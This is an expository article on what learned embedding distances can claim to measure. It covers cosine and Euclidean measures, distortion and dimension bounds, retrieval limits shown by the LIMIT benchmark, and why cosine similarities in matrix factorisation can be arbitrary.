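# When Learned Distance Metrics Reflect the Structure They Claim to Measure

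## What a learned distance is and what it can claim

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model assigns to an input such as a word, a photograph or a sentence. The word also refers to the function that assigns the vectors. Treating the numbers as coordinates makes each input a point in a space, with a distance between any two inputs. These distances are called "learned" because training determines the numbers. Search engines use them to rank documents, and recommendation systems use them to choose products. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, describes the distance between two vectors as a measure of how related two texts are. Many people go further and treat the whole space as a map of meaning, but good search results are not enough to support that interpretation.

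*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li et al., 2026) describes a Google model that places text, images, audio and video in one space with 3,072 dimensions. Each training example consists of a query, an item that matches it and sometimes an item that resembles a match but isn't one. The training penalty falls as the query moves closer to its match relative to the other items in the batch, but the examples don't specify how far apart any two items should be, such as a cat and a dolphin.

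### Two ways to measure, and the rules for a metric

Suppose a model used only two numbers per animal and gave the cat (2, 1), the tiger (4, 2), the seal (2, 2) and the dolphin (1, 2). Euclidean distance is the distance a ruler would measure between two points. To calculate it, we subtract the coordinates, square the differences, add the squares and take the square root. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows drawn from the origin to the points. To calculate it, we multiply the matching coordinates, add the products and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and the arrows' lengths don't affect it.

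| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | 1 − cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–seal | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| cat–dolphin | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| cat–tiger | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The tiger is the farthest of the three from the cat by Euclidean distance but the nearest by angle, so "the distance in the model" means little unless the measure is named. The two measures rank all pairs identically when every vector has length 1, because the squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 − 2 × cosine. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, which is consistent with its advice that the choice of distance function usually matters little. Vectors taken from inside a network are not guaranteed to have length 1, so the two measures can rank them differently.

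In mathematics, a metric is a distance that is never negative, is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. Van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, describe the last condition informally as the rule that detours take longer. Euclidean distance meets all four conditions. The usual cosine distance, 1 − cosine similarity, fails two of them in the table's small space. Cat and tiger are different points, but the distance between them is zero. The direct distance from cat to dolphin is 0.20, but the distance through seal, which lies halfway between them by angle, is only 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

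The second failure is no accident of the numbers. As van Dongen and Enright prove, 1 − cosine curves upwards at small angles (doubling the angle roughly quadruples it), so a stop on the way always shortens the trip. They also give repairs. The angle itself is a metric, and so is √((1 − cosine)/2), provided one counts vectors that point the same way as one point. Both keep the ranking of pairs. Someone who only wants a list of nearest neighbours can therefore ignore the matter. It bites when someone reasons that A is close to B and B to C, so A cannot be far from C. *One Swallow Does Not Make a Summer* (2025), for one, defines "semantic distance" as 1 − cosine. (Human judgements of similarity break some of these rules as well.)

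### Three claims of falling strength

A learned distance can be right or wrong only relative to a target structure, which is the set of similarities or distances it is supposed to reflect, such as a zoological taxonomy or the judgements of a group of people. Choosing the target means deciding what similarity means. For example, Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026) point out in *Binary Sparse Codes* that a distance between handwritten digits that ignores rotation altogether cannot distinguish a six from a nine.

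We write δ for the distance in the target and d for the distance in the model. People who say that a model "reflects" the target may mean any of three things.

- **Proportional distances.** For every pair, d equals δ times one fixed positive number. The map is then an isometric embedding up to scale, and distortion measures how far a map falls short of that.
- **Right order.** For any two pairs of items, d is smaller for one pair exactly when δ is smaller for it. Chatziafratis and Indyk (2023), in *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors*, use this as the definition of an ordinal embedding.
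- **Right neighbours.** For each item, the k items nearest to it by d are the k nearest by δ.

If learned distances are proportional to the true distances, they are also in the right order, because multiplying every distance by the same positive number cannot reverse a comparison. If they are in the right order, they also give each item the right neighbours, because finding an item's neighbours only requires comparing distances from that item. The converse of each implication is false, as an example with four animals placed along a line can show.

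| Pair | Target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dolphin–porpoise | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| cat–tiger | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| tiger–dolphin | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| tiger–porpoise | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| cat–dolphin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| cat–porpoise | 11 | 12 | 12 |

Model A puts the distances in the right order, since its column rises all the way down as the target's does. But its distances are not proportional to the target's, because one has doubled and another has shrunk. Model B has the right neighbours, because from any starting animal it puts the other three in the right order. Yet it places the cat and the tiger closer together than the dolphin and the porpoise, whereas the target has the reverse. All of Model B's errors are in comparisons between two pairs with no animal in common, so lists of neighbours cannot reveal them.

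With more items, the order of distances can constrain their proportions more tightly. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) discusses the case where items gradually fill a region of ordinary Euclidean space. Any placement in the same number of dimensions that preserves the full order of distances must then approach the true layout, up to a similarity transformation. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) notes that location, orientation and scale remain undetermined. Model A can preserve the order despite its errors because four points can move considerably without changing the order of their distances. The result for many items assumes a Euclidean target, a matching number of dimensions and no comparisons out of order, and I would not expect a real model and a real taxonomy to meet all three conditions.

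Which claim someone needs depends on the use. Chatziafratis and Indyk point out that search and recommendation depend on the order of distances and very little on their sizes. They add that people are inconsistent when asked how similar two things are, but quick and accurate when asked to compare, for example whether a cat is more like a tiger or a dolphin. A target built from such comparisons doesn't include the sizes of distances, so nobody can use it to test proportionality directly.

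Two-dimensional plots of embeddings need to be read with particular care. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains that metric multidimensional scaling is designed to preserve all distances, large and small, whereas neighbour-embedding methods such as t-SNE are designed to preserve only the nearest neighbours. OpenAI's guide uses t-SNE to plot food reviews in two dimensions and finds roughly three clusters, one of them mostly negative. Readers can fairly infer from such a plot which reviews group together, but not how far apart the clusters are in the original embedding.

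Real models meet none of the three claims exactly, so researchers report how closely a model meets each one, and a model can do well on one and worse on another. Ramos and colleagues compared several ways of turning images of digits into sparse binary codes. They scored the codes on whether neighbours showed the same digit and on how well the codes preserved the similarity ranking of the original images. No method came first on every measure. An autoencoder matched the cosine similarities between images better than it matched the Euclidean distances, and random projections did the reverse.

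### Two uses of distances

One use of a model's distances is to compare them with a target outside the model. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) does this with physical quantities, whose true distances are not in dispute. Opitz and Michail gave 24 embedding models phrases such as "2 meters" and "7 meters", took each phrase in turn as the anchor, and checked whether cosine similarity ranked the others by their true distance from it. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, scaled so that a perfect ranking gets 100 and a random one gets 0. The models averaged 35.8, which means they ranked about 68% of comparisons correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The best model reached 50.3. In two widely used models, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two look alike as strings.

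Opitz and Michail tested whether the vectors contain the right order but cosine similarity obscures it. They fitted a regression that could give some coordinates more weight than others, and it raised the average on held-out phrases only from 33.4 to 36.4. Measurements are a narrow subject, and a model that handles them badly may still sort animals well. But models with a stronger general reputation did not clearly do better, so reputation is poor evidence of how well a model will do on an untested target.

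The other use compares the geometries of two systems, which may be two networks, two people, or a network and a brain. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. For a network, researchers usually compare a representation, which is the set of embeddings that one layer, or processing stage, produces for a set of inputs.

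Coordinates can't be compared directly between models, since the seventh number in one has no counterpart in another. Distances are more useful. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains that rotating a whole representation changes its coordinates but preserves every Euclidean distance and every angle. Shifting all the points by the same amount preserves the distances but not the angles, which is another reason to name the measure. Researchers therefore compute a dissimilarity matrix for each system, a table of the distances between every pair of items, and compare the tables. The psychologists Shepard and Chipman worked this way in 1970. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) are two current ways to measure the match.

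The distinction between lengths, order and neighbours also matters when comparing two models. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) replaces each raw distance with a neighbour rank, because the two models' raw distances are not on a common scale. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses CKA to compare overall geometry and nearest-neighbour overlap to compare local geometry.

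Agreement between two systems is no evidence that either is right about the world. The two models that put 2.5 metres beside 7.5, for example, agree with each other. Human judgements can be treated as the target that a model ought to match or as a second system with errors of its own. The arithmetic may be identical in both cases, but the conclusion differs.

### Why people read concepts off distances

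Researchers cannot directly look up a concept, such as that of a cat, inside a model. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) states that there is no accepted theory of how large language models organise meaning internally. Researchers have found weekdays and months arranged in circles, and categories arranged as many-sided solids, but these findings do not settle whether another model has the same structure or whether people can adequately interpret it. Distances can be measured without such a theory because they require only vectors, which any neural network produces, and we don't need to know what any coordinate represents.

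Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 participants for short definitions of concepts, turned the definitions into embeddings and measured the distances between them. Their stated premises are that language gives access to the concepts in a person's mind, that embedding spaces preserve semantic structure, and that comparing the vectors geometrically can therefore reveal how the concepts relate. The second premise is the one at issue whenever someone interprets a learned distance as a difference in meaning.

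Their results partly support it, since the embeddings captured coarse groupings much better than the finer differences between people. The embeddings fully recovered which concept and which domain a definition belonged to, even with the target word removed. Predictions of what an individual participant would count as falling under a concept were 63.0% correct, about a third of the way from guessing (50%) to the ceiling set by the participants' own consistency (89.3%).

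Durstewitz and Buehler also mention a higher-stakes use, comparing how humans and models represent fairness, harm or truth. Some researchers consider this comparison critical for deploying AI safely, but misreading it could lead someone to trust a model that has learned a different concept under the same name.

### The order of the checks

Someone deciding whether to trust such a reading can first identify which distance the claim is about, which target or second system it relates that distance to, and which of the three strengths it has. The remaining checks follow in this order.

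1. Find out whether the target structure can fit into the model's space at all, and with how much distortion.
2. Separate what the data and the training objective fixed from what another equally good solution would have left different.
3. Test the distance on classes that were absent from training.
4. For a comparison of two representations, choose a measure that ignores only the differences that do not matter for the claim.
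5. See whether a high or low score goes with any difference in what the networks do.
6. Work out what score two unrelated representations would get.
7. Ask whether a different choice of items would have changed the result.
8. Compare the model's distances with human judgements, allowing for the ways in which people disagree and break the rules for a metric.
9. Look for cases in which the intended concept and a plausible substitute come apart, and see which of them the model follows.

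## Checking that the structure fits the space

A model's distances can disagree with a target because training placed the points badly, or because no arrangement of points in that kind of space has the target's distances. More data may help in the first case but not in the second. So before scoring a model against a taxonomy, it makes sense to find the best score that any arrangement in the space could achieve.

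The usual measure of fit is distortion. Each pair of items has a ratio, which is its distance in the model divided by its distance in the target. The distortion is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. Multiplying all the model's distances by the same positive number doesn't change the distortion, and a distortion of 1 means that the map from target to model preserves all distances up to scale. Wigderson (2017), in *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics*, writes the same definition as an inequality, in which a map has distortion at most c if, after rescaling, every new distance is between the old one and c times the old one.

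In the earlier example, the cat, tiger, dolphin and porpoise lie on a line. Model A doubled the distance from dolphin to porpoise and shrank the distance from tiger to dolphin to 7/8 of its target, so its distortion is 2 ÷ 0.875, or about 2.3. Model B doubled one distance and halved another, so its distortion is 4. Because the target distances came from points on a line, even a one-dimensional space can reproduce them with distortion 1, and all of the distortion here comes from the models. Some other targets can't fit in the model's space without distortion.

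### Two small shapes that no Euclidean space can hold

Suppose a small taxonomy has the category "big cat" and three members, lion, tiger and leopard. If distance is the number of steps in the tree, each species is 1 from the category and 2 from the other species. An exact Euclidean embedding would have to place the category halfway between lion and tiger, and also halfway between lion and leopard. Tiger and leopard would then be at the same point, although they are 2 apart in the tree.

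To see how close one can get, put the category at the origin and write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the positions of the species. Multiplying out the squares gives

|x₁ − x₂|² + |x₁ − x₃|² + |x₂ − x₃|² = 3(|x₁|² + |x₂|² + |x₃|²) − |x₁ + x₂ + x₃|².

The last term cannot increase the right side, so the left side is at most three times the sum in brackets. If we scale the map so that no distance shrinks and call its distortion D, each of the three distances between species is at least 2, so the left side is at least 12. Each of the three distances to the category is at most D, so the right side is at most 9D². Hence D is at least 2/√3, or about 1.15. This bound holds in any number of dimensions, and an equilateral triangle with the category at its center reaches it, so adding dimensions beyond two does not reduce the minimum distortion.

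The same argument for m species gives √(2(m − 1)/m), which stays below √2 for any number of species. The problem arises only because the category is included. If the target covers only species, all at the same depth, a taxonomy fits exactly into Euclidean space with enough dimensions. Anyone comparing a model with a taxonomy should therefore check whether the items mix general terms with specific ones.

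A cycle of four points can't be placed in Euclidean space without distortion. Suppose the four seasons are 1 apart when they follow each other and 2 apart when they are opposite. For any four points A, B, C and D in Euclidean space, the sum of the squared sides minus the sum of the squared diagonals equals |A − B + C − D|², which is never negative. If the embedding is scaled so that no distance shrinks, the squared diagonals sum to at least 4 + 4 = 8, and the squared sides sum to at most four times the square of the distortion. The distortion is therefore at least √2, about 1.41, which a square achieves.

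### A test for any table of distances

Nobody needs a new inequality for each target, because a single calculation settles whether a whole table of distances fits exactly.

1. Square every distance.
2. From each entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and add the mean of the whole table.
3. Multiply everything by −½ and find the eigenvalues.

If the distances come from points in Euclidean space, the result is the table of the points' inner products, with positions measured from their average. Each eigenvalue is then the sum of the points' squared coordinates along one of a set of perpendicular directions, so it cannot be negative. Conversely, a table with no negative eigenvalue always comes from some set of points, and the number of positive eigenvalues is the number of dimensions the points occupy.

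For the big cats the calculation gives this table.

| | Category | Lion | Tiger | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | −3/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Lion | 1/16 | 21/16 | −11/16 | −11/16 |
| Tiger | 1/16 | −11/16 | 21/16 | −11/16 |
| Leopard | 1/16 | −11/16 | −11/16 | 21/16 |

The top-left entry should be the squared distance of the category from the average position, but it is negative, so the distances can't fit exactly in Euclidean space. The eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and −1/4. Classical multidimensional scaling, which draws maps from tables of distances, keeps only the directions with positive eigenvalues. Here that gives the equilateral triangle again, though the method doesn't minimise distortion in general. The seasons have eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and −1. Their negative eigenvalue is larger in size, which is consistent with their larger distortion. When dissimilarities are measured,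 noise alone will usually make some eigenvalues negative, so these count against the target only if they are larger in size than the noise in repeated measurements would produce.

The weaker claims allow a correction that proportional distances do not. Adding the same constant to every squared distance between different items preserves the ranking of pairs and raises all the eigenvalues by half that constant, except one that stays at zero. A large enough constant removes every negative eigenvalue, so any ranking of the distances among n items fits into a Euclidean space with at most n − 1 dimensions. A model trained only on comparisons can therefore, in principle, always satisfy a consistent set of them. But a large constant makes all the distances nearly equal, so the correct order then depends on small differences.

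Squaring the distances can also make a structure fit. The corners of a unit square have squared distances of 1 and 2, which match the steps between seasons in the yearly cycle. Squared distances can match the steps in any tree too, if each edge gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Squared distance can therefore match steps in a taxonomy exactly even when plain distance cannot, so readers should check which of the two a paper has tested.

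### How bad the misfit can get

Jean Bourgain proved in 1985 that any n items, with any metric, fit into Euclidean space with a distortion of at most a constant times log n. Going from a thousand items to a million only doubles this bound. As Wigderson recounts, Linial, London and Rabinovich later gave an efficient algorithm for finding such a map and showed that no better guarantee is possible.

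Their hard case is an expander, a network in which each node has only a few links, yet every large group of nodes is well connected to the rest. It is hard to map into Euclidean space for the same reason the big cats were, which is that the short distances limit the long ones. In any Euclidean map of an expander, the average squared distance over all pairs is at most a fixed multiple of the average squared distance over linked pairs. But in the network itself, if it has n nodes, a typical pair is about log n steps apart. Any such map must therefore stretch the links or shrink the long distances, by a combined factor of about log n.

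About log n dimensions are enough to achieve Bourgain's distortion. Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2025), in *Metric Dimension Reduction Modulus for Superlogarithmic Distortion*, closed a long-standing gap by proving that fewer are not enough in general. Their hard cases are random networks in which every node has the same number of links. The result covers every normed space, meaning every way of measuring a vector's length that respects scaling and the triangle inequality, so switching to a different norm does not remove this limit.

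Trees need much less distortion. For a binary tree of depth h, the best Euclidean distortion grows only as √(log h), which is very slow, but this assumes enough dimensions. A category with 100 species can be embedded in 99 dimensions with a distortion of 1.41. In the plane, discs of radius 1 around species at least 2 apart don't overlap, and all 100 discs must fit inside a disc of radius D + 1, where D is the distortion. Comparing areas gives (D + 1)² ≥ 100, so the distortion is at least 9.

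Some researchers put hierarchies into hyperbolic space for this reason. In this curved space, the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth. If the three big cats are 120° apart around their category in the hyperbolic plane, at a radius of 1, the distance between them is 1.79. The tree requires 2, so the distortion is 1.12. At a radius of 5, the distance is 9.71 and the tree requires 10, so the distortion is only 1.03. Any finite tree fits into the hyperbolic plane with a distortion as close to 1 as one likes, provided its edges are long enough, but long edges push points far from the centre, where their coordinates need many digits. Hyperbolic space doesn't reduce the distortion for the seasons, because the inequality between sides and diagonals holds there too, so choosing a hyperbolic model means assuming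 that the target is a tree.

### How many dimensions distances need

If the target does consist of points in Euclidean space, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma limits how many dimensions a copy needs, regardless of how many the original has. As Larsen and Nelson (2017) state it in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, any n points have a copy in which every squared distance is within a fraction ε of its original value, using a number of dimensions proportional to (log n)/ε².

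The original proof rotates the points at random, keeps the first k coordinates and rescales them. The distance between any one pair then has only a tiny chance of being badly distorted. If k is large enough, these chances sum to less than one over all pairs (about 50 million for 10,000 points), so some rotation must preserve every distance to within the tolerance. A standard explicit bound is k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3), where n is the number of points and ε is the tolerance on squared distances. By this bound, keeping squared distances within 10 per cent takes about 7,900 dimensions for 10,000 points and about 11,800 for a million. The tolerance matters much more than the number of points, since relaxing it to 20 per cent lowers the figure for 10,000 points to about 2,100.

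Larsen and Nelson used a counting argument to show that for some sets of points, no map, linear or nonlinear, can do much better, as long as ε is not extremely small.

1. Start with perpendicular unit vectors and add many further points, each of them the scaled sum of a chosen handful of those vectors.
2. The inner product of a further point with a unit vector is 16ε if the vector belongs to its handful and 0 if it doesn't.
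3. A map that keeps squared distances within ε shifts these inner products by at most 4ε, so a gap of 8ε survives and the copy still reveals every handful.
4. There are so many ways to choose the handfuls that a space with too few dimensions does not contain enough distinguishable arrangements.

They also conjectured the exact form of the answer, which Jain (2026) proved in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*. Up to a constant factor, the number of dimensions required in the worst case is the smallest of three quantities: the original dimension, n − 1, and log(2 + ε²n)/ε². A linear map is always enough. Jain's map repeatedly halves the number of dimensions. At each halving, a random walk freezes any distance that is about to drift too far and continues in the remaining directions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, came up with this construction after Jain gave it a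 reformulation of the problem. With 10,000 points and ε = 0.1, the logarithm drops from 9.2 to 4.6. This does not mean that the required number of dimensions drops from 7,900 to 3,950, because the theorem does not specify the constant.

All of these figures are for keeping the error small on every pair, including the worst. Many applications only need small errors on most pairs, which takes far fewer dimensions. Bartal, Fandina and Larsen (2021), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Dimensionality Reduction for Practical Measures*, consider the average distortion, which is the factor by which a pair's distance grew or shrank, averaged over all pairs. An average of 1 + ε takes about 1/ε² dimensions, however many points there are, and they proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The same holds for stress, a common score that adds up the errors in all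 distances and divides by the total distance. An average error of 10 per cent therefore requires on the order of 100 dimensions, whether there are ten thousand points or ten billion.

The averages can hide large errors in individual pairs. If 1 per cent of pairs are wrong by a factor of 5 and the rest are perfect, the average distortion is only 1.04. Among 10,000 items, that is half a million bad pairs, which may include the ones a reader cares about. A low stress score supports the claim that distances are roughly right overall, but it doesn't establish that the distance between two particular concepts is accurate.

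### Why flat maps mislead

Most people see an embedding as a two-dimensional picture. Three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart, but four cannot. The only point equally far from the three corners of an equilateral triangle is its centre, which is only 0.58 of a side length from each corner. Placing four equidistant items in a plane introduces a distortion of at least √2. A space of 3,072 dimensions can hold 3,073 equidistant points.

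Suppose a model places ten categories about equally far from one another, which is a reasonable way to represent that they are different. Any flat picture of them must put some categories side by side and others at opposite edges. The viewer will see one category "between" two others, although nothing in the embedding corresponds to this. A better drawing algorithm will not solve this in general. Bartal and colleagues note that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are sets of points whose worst-case distortion grows as a power of the number of points.

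UMAP, another popular method, aims like t-SNE to keep only near neighbours together. Roughly, both methods find which points are close in the original space, then move points around the page until those neighbours are together and other points are not. Both also set the scale of closeness separately for each point, so a tight cluster and a loose one may appear about the same size. The width of a cluster is therefore no more reliable than the gap between two clusters.

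These plots are still useful for finding mislabelled items or unexpected groups because, as their defenders point out, they are meant to show neighbourhoods, not gaps. But a flat map also limits how many points can share a nearest neighbour. If two points both have a point c as their nearest neighbour, they are at least as far from each other as from c, and so at least 60° apart as seen from c. At most six points can therefore share a nearest neighbour. In an embedding with many dimensions, a general word could be the nearest neighbour of dozens of specific ones, and the plot would have to give most of them a different nearest neighbour. Anyone relying on a plot can measure what share of each item's k nearest neighbours in the embedding are still among its k nearest in the plot. Researchers use the same kind of overlap to compare two representations.

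### When only the neighbours matter

A search engine needs only the weakest of the three claims, right neighbours, to hold, except that queries and documents have separate vectors. It scores each document by the inner product of its vector with the query's and returns the k documents with the highest scores.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argued that a single vector per document can't always capture which documents are relevant to which queries. Relevance can be written as a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it isn't. The table's sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which the inner products of query and document vectors can have those signs. If the sign rank is r, correct retrieval needs at least r − 1 dimensions, and r are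 always enough. Sign rank can be arbitrarily large, so for any fixed number of dimensions there are sets of queries for which no embedding can retrieve the right documents.

A table in which every possible pair of documents is the answer to some query needs only five dimensions, however many documents there are, even though the number of pairs grows quickly. Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl found the reason in 1985, and *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) explains the construction in terms of embeddings.

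1. Give each document its own number t and the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴).
2. Treat a query's five coordinates as the coefficients of a polynomial. Its inner product with a document is then the value of the polynomial at t.
3. To return two particular documents, choose a polynomial that is positive at their two numbers and negative at all the others. It has to cross zero at most four times, and a polynomial of degree four can do that.

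For k relevant documents, the same trick takes 2k + 1 dimensions. Weller and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that the sign rank for this table depends only on k, and they base their argument on a different bound, which accounts for the margin.

The margin measures how clearly the scores separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. With all vectors scaled to length 1, a margin of m means that relevant documents score at least m and irrelevant ones at most −m. The polynomial trick guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻⁸ for 46 documents and k = 2, and about 7 × 10⁻²¹ for 50,000 documents. A standard 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so rounding could erase the difference between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents.

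For all possible sets of k documents, the best margin achievable in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k) when k is large and n, the number of documents in the collection, is much larger. Bangachev and colleagues proved that coming within a constant factor of this margin requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), and that this many is also sufficient. For k = 2, going from 50,000 documents to a billion only doubles that number. This slow growth seems to explain much of why search over huge collections works with about a thousand dimensions. It also weakens the idea that single vectors will fail simply because a collection is large, though the theorem assumes the vectors can be placed anywhere, while a language model has to compute them from text.

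Stronger claims about what a model can represent require more dimensions. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) studies models that complete facts such as "this drug treats which disease?" by ranking candidate answers. Such a model needs at least n − 1 dimensions to be able to produce every possible ranking of n candidates. With one dimension and three candidates, for instance, it can produce only two of the six rankings, one the reverse of the other. Reproducing exact scores for a given set of facts is also more demanding than getting the signs right. If each of 10,000 candidates is the sole answer to one question, exact scores require at least 9,999 dimensions, while three are enough for the signs.

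### What the LIMIT scores measure

Weller and colleagues also ran experiments, which have attracted more attention than the theorem. They began with "free" embeddings, which are vectors that an optimiser adjusts directly, without a language model, until every query returns its two documents. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the optimiser failed. It failed at 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 47 with 12 and 626 with 45. They fitted a cubic curve to these results and extrapolated that the optimiser would fail at 4 million documents with 1,024 dimensions and 250 million with 4,096.

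But five dimensions are enough in principle for all of these cases, so the curve can't be a property of the space. Bangachev and colleagues found that it came largely from the training loss when they repeated the experiment with a different one. The original loss, InfoNCE, rewards scoring a query's relevant document above the others. They replaced it with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query–document pair separately as a match or a non-match. The optimiser then succeeded in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, and reached larger margins.

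The LIMIT dataset presents the problem in plain English. Each document lists what an invented person likes, and each query asks who likes one thing, for example apples. Exactly two documents are relevant to each of the 1,000 queries. The relevant documents come from a group of 46, a size chosen because 46 documents form 1,035 pairs, so nearly every pair is the answer to a query. The full version places these among 50,000 documents, and the small version has only the 46. The table gives the percentage of relevant documents that each system found, at its full size.

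| System | Dimensions | Small version, top 2 | Full version, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 29.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| ModernColBERT (several vectors per document) | – | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| BM25 (word matching) | – | 97.8 | 93.6 |

Guessing would score about 4 per cent on the small version and 0.2 per cent on the full one. The single-vector models clearly do better than that, but they still do very badly on very easy questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and all the queries together, answered every query correctly. BM25 does well because the queries and documents share words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms, its score on the small version fell by more than 89 per cent,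 compared with 39 per cent for Qwen3.

The free embeddings solved the small version with 12 dimensions, while the models fail with hundreds of times as many, so a lack of dimensions does not seem to explain the failure. Scores do rise steadily as the models use more of their coordinates. Promptriever scores 6.1 per cent on the small version with its first 32 coordinates and 54.3 per cent with all 4,096. But cutting a vector short discards coordinates the model was relying on, so these scores don't show how many dimensions a better arrangement would need.

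Weller and colleagues also tried training on similar questions about other items, but it barely helped. The share of relevant documents ranked in the top ten rose from almost nothing to 2.8 per cent at best. Training on the test questions themselves raised it above 98 per cent, even with 32 dimensions. So the network can produce a suitable arrangement when trained on the answers, but it doesn't produce one from the text of new documents. They conclude that the small version of LIMIT points to weaknesses other than dimension. LIMIT is good evidence that strong general-purpose embeddings can get neighbours wrong on simple material, but it does little to show that this happens because the vectors are too short.

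### From the bounds to a particular model

None of the theorems is about trained networks. Bourgain's theorem and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma establish that a good arrangement exists, but training may never find it. The lower bounds show only that some set of points is hard to embed, and a given taxonomy may not resemble an expander or Larsen and Nelson's point sets. Most of the results also leave constants unspecified, so a formula alone can't establish that a model has enough dimensions.

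It is better to measure how well a specific target fits the space. One can run the eigenvalue test on the table of target distances, then have an optimiser place free points in a space with the model's number of dimensions and record the distortion or the share of correct neighbours it reaches. If the free points do well and the model does badly, the space is not the obstacle. If the free points do badly too, the space may be the obstacle, or the optimiser may have failed to find a good arrangement, as happened with InfoNCE. Only a proof, like those for the big cats and the seasons, can rule out every arrangement.

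## Finding out what training fixed and what it left free

Even when a target fits into a model's space, training may not determine where the points go. Training adjusts numbers to make a loss small, and very different sets of numbers can give the same loss. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every equally good solution. If two solutions fit the data equally well but give different distances from cat to dolphin, the data did not determine that distance. Its value in a particular model then depends on something else, such as the random starting point or a setting that someone chose for other reasons.

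Some differences between solutions are harmless, such as a rotation of the whole space. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) rotated a set of word vectors, which changed the coordinates of "ultraviolet" and "light" but left their cosine similarity at 0.485. When equally good solutions differ by more than a rotation, the similarities themselves can change.

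### The same predictions with three different cosines

Many recommender systems use matrix factorisation, which starts from a table of users and the items they chose. It gives each user and each item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item by the inner product of their vectors. Training adjusts the vectors until the predictions match the table. People often measure how similar two items are by the cosine between their vectors, although training never used that cosine.

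Suppose two films have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users have vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1). The first user's predicted interest is 3 for the first film and 1 for the second, and the second user's is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. If we multiply the first coordinate of each film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of each user by 3, the changes cancel in every inner product, so all four predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if we divide the films' first coordinates by 3 and multiply the users' by 3.

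| Version | Films | Users | Cosine between films | Cosine between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (2, 1), (2, −1) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Films' first axis × 3 | (3, 1), (3, −1) | (2/3, 1), (2/3, −1) | 0.8 | −0.38 |
| Films' first axis ÷ 3 | (1/3, 1), (1/3, −1) | (6, 1), (6, −1) | −0.8 | 0.95 |

The films come out as unrelated, similar or nearly opposite, and we could not determine which is right from any amount of data about what users chose.

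Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this freedom allows a different scaling factor for each axis. When there are as many axes as items, one choice of factors makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Another choice gives users the same cosines as their rows in the raw table, so the similarities between users reflect nothing the model learned.

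### What the penalty on large numbers settles

Training usually includes regularisation, a penalty on large numbers that discourages the model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. The first applies to the product of the two tables of vectors. Stretching one table and shrinking the other leaves the product unchanged, so this penalty is the same for all the versions above and does not fix the scaling. The second applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately. Stretching the item vectors raises their penalty and shrinking the user vectors lowers theirs. Only one balance gives the lowest total, so the solution is unique up to rotation.

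The penalty on the product gave the better predictions on held-out data in earlier work that Steck and colleagues cite, so someone who picks a model by its accuracy may pick the one with arbitrary cosines.

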